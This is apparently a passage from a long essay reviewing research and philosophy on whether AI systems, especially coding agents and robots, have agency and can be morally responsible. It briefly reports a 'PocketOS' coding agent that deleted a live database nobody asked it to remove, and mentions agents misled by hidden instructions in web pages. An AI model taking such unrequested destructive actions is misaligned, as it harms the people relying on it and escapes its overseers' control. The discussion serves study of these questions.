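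Cursor's reward scheme shows what a model can learn from such a loop. In the company's simplified example, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model gains by making one only when *p* is above 25%. To score well, it has to become sensitive to how people will respond to its own output. This is a small part of what Pezzulo and colleagues think organisms learn from the start.

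Developers still seem to release the leading general-purpose chatbots as separate versions with fixed weights. An agent sees the results of its actions during a task, but that feedback is lost when the conversation ends unless a developer trains on it.

### Rewards, movements and predicted results

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes physical agents from "offline" AI by a closed loop, in which an action changes the world and the changed world produces the next input. Systems can learn different things from such a loop. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes a theory of the brain in which each area of the cortex learns two functions. One predicts the next sensory state from the current state and an action, and the other chooses an action suited to the current state. Most artificial systems concentrate on one of the two.

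Coding agents learn mainly to choose actions. In *DeepSWE*, Luo, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 4,500 software problems. The model read files, edited code and ran programs inside a sandbox, and it received a reward of 1 if its final code passed the tests and 0 if it didn't. Training of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem. If 3 out of 10 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.3. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely, because their reward is 0.7 above the average, and the actions in the failed attempts less likely, because their reward is 0.3 below it. After 200 rounds of updates, the model's score on a standard set of software problems rose by about 20 percentage points, to 42.2%. Later agents do far better, but few developers have published their methods in such detail.

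The reward shows only that an attempt worked, not what each command did. Developers also usually leave tool outputs out of the training target, so the model isn't directly trained to predict them. It may learn to predict them anyway because doing so helps it succeed. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent can see the environment's full state, which a coding agent can't.

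Robot models work similarly but produce movements instead of commands. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and outputs a short sequence of movements for the robot's joints. Most of these models first learned by imitating people who operated robots by remote control. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence added the robot's own attempts and corrections from human operators to the training data. A separate network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing the task. Actions that made more progress than expected counted as good, and the robot model learned to distinguish them from the rest and produce them on request. With this training, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

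World models learn the other function, predicting what an action will do. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe one in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, which included the arms' movements. To move a cup to a place shown in a photograph, the system works as follows:

1. It converts the current camera image and the photograph of the goal into lists of numbers that summarise them.
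2. It proposes many short sequences of arm movements.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the summary of the image that would result.
4. The system picks the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to that of the goal.
5. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

This is nearly the same as choosing the policy with the lowest risk in the formula for *G*, without the terms that reward gathering information. The system replans after every movement because, as *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, a plan in a realistic setting needs constant revision as new perceptions come in. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object.

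Meta's system predicts the results of its own actions with a world model trained on movements that people had made by remote control. The results of the system's own actions never corrected the model's weights, and each new image corrects only the system's estimate of where things are. Physical Intelligence's robot did learn from its own results, but it learned which movements to make, not what they would look like. A system that both predicted the results of its actions and learned from them would come closer to the organisms Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind.

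### Does it matter who acts?

*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) reports the classic evidence, an experiment with ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around a lit, striped drum while a system of bars carried the other along in a small gondola. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walker changed its view by its own steps. The walkers learned to reach out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop under glass. The riders did neither, but caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lit room.

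This suggests that animals need to act to learn how vision and movement fit together. It does not show that they need to act to learn other things, and the riders may have done worse because they were bored. *Attention as an alternative to self-induced motion for perceptual behavior of kittens* (Walk, Shepherd and Miller, 1988) reported that kittens that couldn't walk about still learned to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch.

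Acting seems to help human infants understand other people's actions too. Three-month-olds can't grasp objects well and don't seem to see the purpose when others grasp them. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants of this age wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, they recognised the same action when an experimenter performed it in a similar mitten.

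Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of the kitten experiment with software. One program learned Atari games by playing them. A second program of the same design learned from the first one's games, in the same order, but never chose a move in training. When the second program played, it usually did much worse. It would overrate some move that the first program rarely made, and since it could not try the move itself, nothing corrected the error. Replacing even a small share of the second program's training data with its own games closed much of the gap. Both programs trained on the same data in the same way in the original comparison, so boredom can't explain the difference.

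In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found much more favourable results for passive learning. In their simplest game, several variables influence one another in a hidden pattern. An expert changes the variables one at a time to see their effects, then uses what it learns to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A model learned from recordings of the expert that left out every game in which one particular variable affected another. In the test, the model played the game itself, and the missing link was the one that mattered. It experimented as the expert had, discovered the link and used it.

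A large language model, trained only to predict text, could also apply such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. So a passive learner can learn how to find things out, even if its data don't contain the answer, provided it can act later. The argument in *Generating meaning* is too strong if it implies that only a system that has acted can learn to separate cause from correlation. Clark's reader in the library can learn from the books how to run an experiment, and will be able to run one when given access to a laboratory. But the recordings came from an expert who had experimented, so somebody still had to act.

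Later work suggests that models can know a strategy without reliably following it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 models play slot-machine games like the one Ortega and colleagues simulated. The models tended to settle on whichever arm had paid best so far and left others untried. The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history. In one test, 87% of the models' written calculations were correct, but the models often pulled a different arm from the one their calculations favoured. Training them with rewards on their own games made them explore more and act more consistently with their reasoning.

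Rewards may not be necessary for such gains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, took recordings of experts using websites and other software. At each step, they had a language model try alternative actions and then trained it to predict what happened, with no score for success. Across eight environments, models with this extra training usually did better than models that only imitated the experts. The extra training also gave them more information about each environment, and no comparison model learned from another model's attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the actions being the model's own.

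Together, the machine experiments suggest that a system can learn a good deal about causes from other agents' actions, but needs the results of its own actions to find errors in its own behaviour. The padlock experiment by Douglas and colleagues is consistent with this, since practice corrected the model's expectations much more than its guesses. Knowing how one's own attempts tend to turn out is a modest part of a sense of agency, and a system could not easily learn this from observing others, because those observations would not include its own errors.

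### An agent with a built-in sense of control

Researchers have also tried to build a sense of control directly. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulated agent that rates how well it is controlling its actions and uses the rating to decide how to act. The paper compares the agent to an inline skater, who can chat with a friend on smooth ground, compensates for small bumps without thinking, and slows down or walks if her skates no longer go where she steers them.

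The agent has two layers of control:

- The sensorimotor layer carries out movements and predicts their effects. Its sense of control depends on how well the predictions come true.
- The cognitive layer chooses strategies. Its sense of control is a belief about how well the current strategy is working, which draws on reports from the layer below and on the wider situation.

Suppose the agent steers 10 units to the right and moves only 6. A single miss might be noise, and the lower layer can correct it. If the misses continue, the upper layer's rating falls too, and the agent may switch to a more cautious strategy. The ratings also determine how much weight the agent gives new evidence relative to its earlier predictions. In simulations with predictable and unpredictable situations, Kahl and colleagues found that the agent needed to balance the two layers correctly, and that its sense of control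 could help it do this.

The simulated agent uses its comparator continually because its next action depends on the result. The language models in Lindsey's experiment judged whether they had meant a word only when asked, and the judgement had no further use. Kahl and colleagues don't claim that the agent feels anything. They also leave out body ownership and explicit judgements of agency, so the agent couldn't answer if someone asked whether it had done something.

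Their design also estimates how much control the agent will have if it takes a given action in given conditions. This forward-looking estimate may be the more useful part for an agent with access to a live database. A skater who wobbles can slow down, but the PocketOS agent had no small mismatch to learn from because its first mismatch was the loss of the database.

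## Which systems count as agents

Computer scientists often call a system an agent if it senses its surroundings and acts on them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) notes that an electric door does both, but the door has no real control over what it does. Philosophers and some AI researchers have proposed stricter tests. These tests give different results for language models mainly because some depend on a system's present abilities, others on its history, and others on whether it is alive.

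### Degrees of agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a strict dividing line. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals and using its resources to pursue them.
3. Expectation: estimating how valuable each available behaviour would be.
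4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

A system can therefore have some of the abilities that make up agency and lack others. A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a room and switch itself on when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A grain of sand may follow a similar path to the larva's, but it isn't an agent, because only the current moves it.

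Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that people still need a threshold, because calling something an agent changes how they treat it. People rely on machines, but they trust agents and give them responsibilities. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's own threshold requires a system's actions to depend on what it has learned and done as an individual. In 2024 they concluded that language models did not meet this threshold, but that a design combining memory with tools might eventually do so.

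### Would it act differently if the results were different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock stuck in a pipe does not fit, even though it reduces the flow of water as a valve would, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

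Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The two figures reverse if experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, or if they make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has learned about either change will start going left. Its choice counts as a decision because it changes in this way.

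A further experiment separates goals from means. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that the cheese was the goal and the mouse's position was only a means to it.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

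### Learning from reward

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system came to behave as it does. The philosopher Fred Dretske had argued that an output is an action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state that tracks something in the environment. Butlin objects that this would count AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, as an agent. AlexNet learned to output "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, but it isn't pursuing anything.

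Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system's outputs must affect what it encounters next, and training must favour outputs for what they contribute over a whole episode. This is how reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, usually works. One common method stores an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow from each action *a* in each state *s*, and after each action adjusts the estimate in the direction of:

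R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose fetching a key gives no reward, opening a door with it gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9. Once the program has learned the value of opening the door, the adjustment for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program learns to fetch the key because it can then open the door.

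A program that plays a slot machine generally does not qualify as an agent on this view, because its pulls don't change the situation it faces next. This excludes the program that Ortega and colleagues used to show correct treatment of one's own choices. A system can therefore treat its outputs as interventions without producing them for the sake of later results.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) describes the agency that comes from reward as minimal. Systems that also use a model of their environment to look ahead can have a further form of agency, which Butlin thinks can reasonably be called acting for reasons.

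### Maintaining oneself

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) start from living things and set three conditions for agency, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets. It constantly rebuilds its own chemistry and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). Because it could die, some substances are good for it and others bad, whatever anyone else thinks (normativity). It also regulates its own contact with the sugar instead of merely drifting into it (interactional asymmetry). They include the last condition because a system's needs can be met by someone else's actions, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient.

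Some accounts of agency don't require metabolism. Like a metabolism, a person's habits can form a self-sustaining network, which the person preserves by acting on them, so a non-living system might in principle qualify as an agent.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes three levels of agency. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and requires interactivity, some independence and the ability to adapt. Autonomous agents can also set their own goals, choose among worthwhile options and critically revise their values. Moral agents can also be answerable for meeting moral requirements, unlike a bear that steals food from campers, which acts on purpose but does nothing blameworthy.

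### The tests applied to three systems

A base model, a chat assistant and a tool-using agent can share most of their weights and still be classified differently. In the table, the base model only continues text, the assistant only converses, and the agent was trained with rewards for completing tasks, like coding agents rewarded for passing tests.

| Test | Base model continuing text | Post-trained chat assistant | Tool-using agent trained on results |
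| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven capacities (Chai and Railton) | Low profile: it represents much about the world but has no goal against which to weigh its outputs | Middling: it can plan and check an answer, but acts only by replying | High: it plans, acts and responds to results, but people set its final goals |
| Changed results (Kenton and colleagues) | Fails: its outputs had no results in pretraining, and it writes whatever usually comes next | Partly passes: training fitted it to people's ratings, and it can adapt to what a user tells it | Passes if its training counts as part of it; otherwise passes only where it notices changed results and adapts |
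| Learning from reward (Butlin) | Fails: in training, its outputs never affected its later inputs | Depends on its training: imitation is not enough, but rewards for whole replies may be | Passes: training favoured early steps for what they led to |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Fails: people maintain it, and a prompt sets it going | Fails for the same reasons | Fails, though tools and memory make it more of a source of its own behaviour |
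| Basic agency (Formosa and colleagues) | Fails: it pursues no goal in an environment | Fails: it responds to people, but its objectives come from its developers | Fails for the same reason, though it interacts and adapts more |
| Autonomous and moral agency (Formosa and colleagues) | Fails: it cannot set goals or revise values | Fails: it cannot critically revise the values it got from training | Fails for the same reason |

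Some of these verdicts come directly from the works named. Butlin rules out base models, Barandiaran and Almendros discuss ChatGPT and its extensions, and Formosa and colleagues reject current AI systems in general. The others come from applying the published criteria to cases that their authors did not discuss in this form.

Whether the assistant passes Butlin's test depends on what counts as one output. The model continues from its own earlier words, so a reward for the whole reply favours those words partly for what they make possible later. But if the whole reply is a single output and the training ends there, the assistant is closer to the slot-machine player. If training rewarded how an entire conversation turned out, the assistant would pass even with each reply counted as a single output.

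The base model does worst on these tests. The randomness in its sampling doesn't help, because a random draw is not a choice, as Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Its results still depend on the set-up. Lampinen and colleagues found that a large model trained only to predict text could copy a strategy of experimenting after seeing a few worked examples. A base model prompted this way and connected to real tools might pass the causal test, but it would still fail Butlin's.

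### When the weights no longer change

According to Kenton and colleagues, a learned policy that is frozen after training is generally not an agent, because it would behave the same way if its actions began to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent because a different environment would have produced a different policy. Developers usually release models with fixed weights, so this criterion seems to exclude nearly every AI agent in use.

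Suppose a coding agent has learned to store old files with the command "archive" and destroy them with the command "remove", and an engineer swaps what the two commands do. There are four cases:

- If the engineer makes the swap before training, rewards teach the model to use the commands the other way round. The training process adapts.
- If the swap comes after training and nothing reveals it, the model types "archive", destroys the file and will do so again. The model does not adapt.
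- If the tool reports that it has permanently deleted the file, the model may switch commands for the next one, with the same weights.
- If the instructions mention the swap, the model may get even the first file right.

The last two cases look much like what people do. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans usually change their behaviour when "suitably informed" about new consequences, and they note that ordinary language is enough to inform a person. It is also enough to explain a rule change to a language model, though not to the typical game-playing network of 2022. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the causal test into a graded one. They say language models have "contextual" adaptation, which needs no change in the weights, and rank it below a robotic gripper's ability to update its own parameters.

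The test is whether a system's later choices change once it has evidence of new consequences, wherever it stores that evidence. One might object that the model's policy hasn't changed, since it still gives the same probabilities for the same text and only the text is different. But this objection would exclude people too, because one could describe a person as a fixed rule that turns a lifetime of experience into actions, with the ability to learn built into the rule.

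*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In one experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved through small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, with the same weights. But the model could see the whole maze and had read the rules, so it could work out the consequences of its actions in advance and didn't have to discover them.

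The system in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) discovers how a company database responds to its edits. It alters a field and looks for changes that it did not make directly. If it edits the quantity on an order and the total changes too, it writes down a rule linking them. It can revise or delete the rule when the database starts to behave differently. The language model's weights never change, so all the adaptation happens in the written rules. The system also has to keep track of which changes it made, because it can identify side effects only by separating them from its own edits.

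The agent here could be the model alone or the model together with its notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such systems to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. Abel, Khetarpal and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system. The objection seems too strong. A passenger's speed is also relative, to the train or to the ground, but it has a definite value once someone specifies which. In the database example, the model adapts across tasks with its notes but not without them.

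Butlin reaches the opposite conclusion from Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems. On Butlin's view, an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it, so a system that learned from rewards remains an agent after the learning stops. Butlin accepts that two systems with the same behaviour can therefore differ in agency. If developers train a second model to imitate the first, the copy is not an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to results.

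Models trained to copy other models are common. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the company DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning, then trained smaller models on them. If an agent and its copy would both respond to an unexpected result by changing what they do, it's hard to see why only one of them should count as acting. Butlin's view better explains where a system's goals came from, but the causal test is more useful for predicting what the system will do.

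### Goals that come from someone else

Chai and Railton note that people still set most AI systems' final goals. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there. Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy in means without autonomy in ends. Formosa and colleagues go further and conclude that AI systems' goal-directedness is only apparent, because the systems optimise objectives that others specified.

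One reply is that people didn't choose their first goals either, and bacteria didn't choose to need sugar. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and parents, schools and advertisers gave them many of their other goals. If goals from outside didn't count, nothing would have goals of its own. Butlin's account explicitly treats a history of learning as a source of a system's goals, much as natural selection gives a heart its function.

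Formosa and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others have imposed on them, and say that AI systems also cannot examine and revise their values. But the comparison undermines their claim about basic agency. A person brought up to believe that she must always obey may lack autonomy, yet she still cooks, travels and raises children on purpose. The objection therefore supports the claim that AI systems lack autonomous agency, but it doesn't show that they don't act.

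Whether a model can examine its own values is harder to settle. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) links this reflective level of agency to introspection, which was unreliable in language models in the experiments on planted thoughts. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a model must track users' reasons in order to deal with their demands, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own. One answer is that the model may have no reasons of its own, just as a translator can follow an argument between two strangers without taking a side.

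Post-trained models show something like preferences that no user gave them. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude favoured the result that led to a task it tends to prefer. The PocketOS agent also formed an intermediate goal of its own, a deletion that nobody had asked for. In both cases, the goal went beyond the current instructions, though training may well have supplied the preference and the user's task prompted the deletion.

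Barandiaran and Almendros have a better basis for the objection because their point concerns stakes rather than origins, as does Pezzulo and colleagues' point about hunger and thirst. When a chatbot fails to answer a question, it fails only by its developers' standard. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that ChatGPT doesn't notice its mistakes unless prompted. This is no longer generally true, since agents now correct some of their errors without help. But an agent that fixes a failing program is still meeting a standard that someone else chose. This matters only if agency requires a system to have something to lose, and neither Kenton and colleagues nor Butlin requires that.

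The causal test has trouble with borrowed goals for a different reason. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that acts only to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must infer from the person's behavior. Because the robot and the person share one goal, the procedure for finding agents assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error in the procedure and hope to correct it.

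### Attempts to measure agency

Most recent measures capture one ingredient of agency, and researchers have tried them mainly on small or simulated systems.

Arghal and colleagues measure goal-directedness by examining both a model's behaviour and its internals. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because a system that fails to reach a goal may be pursuing something else or may lack the ability to reach it. In their maze tests, GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes as the mazes grew from 7 to 15 squares across and as the researchers added walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

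With the door gone and the key useless, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves still took it towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). The model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

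The researchers then trained small classifiers on the model's internal states and recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so a move that looks pointless can make sense if the map has the goal in the wrong place. The internal states held more of the map and of the model's longer plans before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. These results come from one fairly small model in one kind of maze.

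Another approach measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later observes. This quantity, called empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that the choice of action *A* can carry about the observation *O* that follows:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. With two actions that reliably lead to different observations, it is 1 bit. If each action has its usual result only 90% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If both actions always lead to the same observation, it is 0.

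Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, tested empowerment as a measure of agency on simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. An agent could go left, go right or first consult a cue, and the outcomes included cheese and a shock. The researchers altered the agents' models of the maze to produce versions with zero, intermediate and high agency, and could distinguish these versions by their empowerment. They calculated empowerment from the observations an agent expects, so an agent with mistaken expectations could score high while controlling very little. Such a score would be closer to a measure of the sense of agency than of agency itself.

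*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the idea to language models by estimating empowerment from the text record of an agent's observations and actions. It averages the estimate over the situations the agent actually reaches and treats the result as an indicator of general capability. This estimate measures influence rather than purpose, so a login key with broader permissions could raise an agent's score without changing the model or its goals.

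Kagan and colleagues propose a minimum requirement instead of a score. They sort systems by how they process information. Class I systems only react, as a simple on/off thermostat does. Class II systems have a memory but always process information by the same rules. In Class III systems, past activity changes the rules. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They illustrate the scheme with thermostats and memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

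A frozen language model is hard to place in this scheme. Its weights are fixed, which suggests Class II, but earlier text changes how it processes later text, which resembles Class III. The frozen-weights problem therefore also arises when measuring agency. There is little evidence to resolve it, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found few studies of such systems in interaction.

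## Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what one does, and neither agency nor causing harm is enough for it. The PocketOS agent helped cause the loss of the database, but that alone doesn't make it morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect may deserve no blame, even though she caused harm.

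A person with an excuse is answerable for her actions in general, but not for the one the excuse covers. Young children are exempt instead, because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. An AI agent tricked by instructions hidden in a web page might have an excuse, but the larger question is whether all AI agents are exempt.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. The control condition requires that it was up to the agent whether to perform the action, and the epistemic condition concerns what the agent knew. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) write in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* that a wrongdoer must be aware of the action itself, that it is wrong, its likely consequences and at least one permissible alternative. It is enough that she could easily call these things to mind and that they guide what she does, even if she isn't thinking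 about them at the time. An absent-minded driver, for example, still steers around pedestrians.

### What control requires

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that control requires an agent to have been able to do something else. In his example, a man called Jones is considering doing something that another man, Black, wants him to do. Black can force the decision and will do so if Jones wavers, but Jones never wavers and acts for his own reasons. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Jones still had some alternative, if only to waver.

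A language model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so one that always picked the likeliest token would always give the same output for that text. If responsibility required more than one possible future, such a model could not be responsible, and neither could people if the laws of nature fix everything they do. Compatibilists think people could be responsible even then.

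John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential compatibilist account in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On their view, people have the control that moral responsibility requires if the process that produces their action is their own and responds to reasons. They focus on the process rather than the person because of cases like Harry Frankfurt's, in which Black will make Jones perform an action if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, but his ordinary way of making decisions could still have responded to a reason not to act.

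Responding to reasons involves recognising them (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to follow an understandable pattern and to include some moral reasons. A woman who would refuse to pay $1,000 for a basketball ticket but would pay $2,000 lacks such a pattern. Their requirement for reactivity is much weaker, since ordinary wrongdoers often recognise good reasons not to do something and do it anyway. The process that produces the action only has to be one that would lead the agent to act on at least one good reason to do otherwise.

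### How to check a model for control

Researchers could test the first half of this account in a sealed copy of a company's systems, where a coding agent can solve a login problem by deleting a storage volume. They would run the task 100 times with each of three descriptions of what the volume holds, and also ask the agent whether each description is a reason not to delete it.

| What the volume holds | Deletions by an agent with an orderly pattern | Deletions by an agent with an erratic one |
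| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposable test data | 90 | 90 |
| Customer records with a backup | 30 | 2 |
| The only copy of the customer records | 2 | 60 |

The figures are invented. The agent's answers would show how well it recognizes reasons against deleting (its receptivity), and its deletions would show how far it acts on those reasons (its reactivity). A single refusal to delete would be little evidence of reactivity, because a model that samples its words will occasionally stop by chance. The test is whether the agent's rate of deletion depends on the reasons against deleting.

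Models seem better at recognising reasons than at acting on them. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that in healthcare cases, models judged patients' responsibility much as people do but refused to act on those judgements. This is not a clear failure to act on reasons, since the models might have refused for another reason, such as that treatment shouldn't depend on fault. Gemma models showed the failure more clearly when they calculated which slot-machine arm was best and then pulled another. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues more generally that a system can represent complex moral judgements without controlling what it judges.

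The ownership half is harder to test. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises it as requiring agents to understand and accept the process by which they make moral decisions. Fischer also uses ownership to distinguish two kinds of manipulation. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he thinks a person can be responsible even if someone designed her from the beginning to do what she did, but not if someone was directly manipulating her at the time.

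By this standard, training would not automatically relieve a model of responsibility, but a prefill or a concept planted in its activations could. Researchers could use good logs to detect such interference, but not to tell whether the model accepts how it makes decisions. The model's own word is weak evidence of that, because training also shaped what it says about itself. A better test might be whether the acceptance affects its behavior. If a model says it agrees with a rule against deleting data, researchers can check whether it keeps to the rule when a user offers it a bad reason to break it.

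### Keshet's argument against responsibility

Keshet argues that no such test could show a language model to be responsible, because models built on the transformer, the network design behind most of them, lack what responsibility requires. The argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments. A person who deliberately deceives someone has committed to a course of action and can be asked to justify it. A person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has not.
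2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to the person who has it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer reading of 22°C means something only to whoever reads it. Self-attributed action means that agents can take what they do as their own.
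3. The free will that matters for responsibility consists of this kind of agency. It does not consist of being unpredictable.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth premises alone. The third premise connects the argument to the debate about free will, but someone who rejects that premise can still accept the rest of the argument.

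In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections, including one based on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it will do. Keshet replies that being able to predict a system this way doesn't show that anything has meaning for it.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they hold that a machine with the right internal organisation would have the same mental states as a person. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so this reply addresses a cruder view that considers only inputs and outputs. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning, which is the claim functionalists deny.

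The third objection comes from compatibilism. Keshet accepts that free will doesn't require randomness, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. Both can govern it. A model could learn from correlations that people don't destroy the only copy of something valuable, and then show an orderly pattern in the deletion test. Fischer and Ravizza's condition on reasons concerns the pattern, however the system acquired it.

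The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral reasoning. Keshet replies that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

### Does the fourth premise hold?

Keshet supports the fourth premise by saying that models learn from existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining, but in post-training with rewards, models such as DeepSWE learn from attempts they have sampled themselves. That training favours some outputs because of the results they produce, not just because people tend to write such things.

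Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, and the correction doesn't change that. But the draw matters less than the title suggests. A developer can switch off the randomness so that the model always takes the most likely token, and it would be odd if this setting decided whether the model was responsible. How the model came to make some outputs more likely than others matters more. Keshet could reply that rewards don't help make the model responsible because other people choose them. That objection would be about whether the model's tendencies are its own, and wouldn't depend on sampling.

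Keshet also claims that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown their outputs, and that producing those outputs involves no self-reference. The authorship experiments count against the strongest form of this claim. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it had meant an inserted word, its answer depended partly on its internal state. But this ability was unreliable and fell well short of commitment. A person who disowns a promise denies that she owes anyone anything because of it, which goes beyond reporting that the words don't sound like hers. The experiments did not test for that kind of denial.

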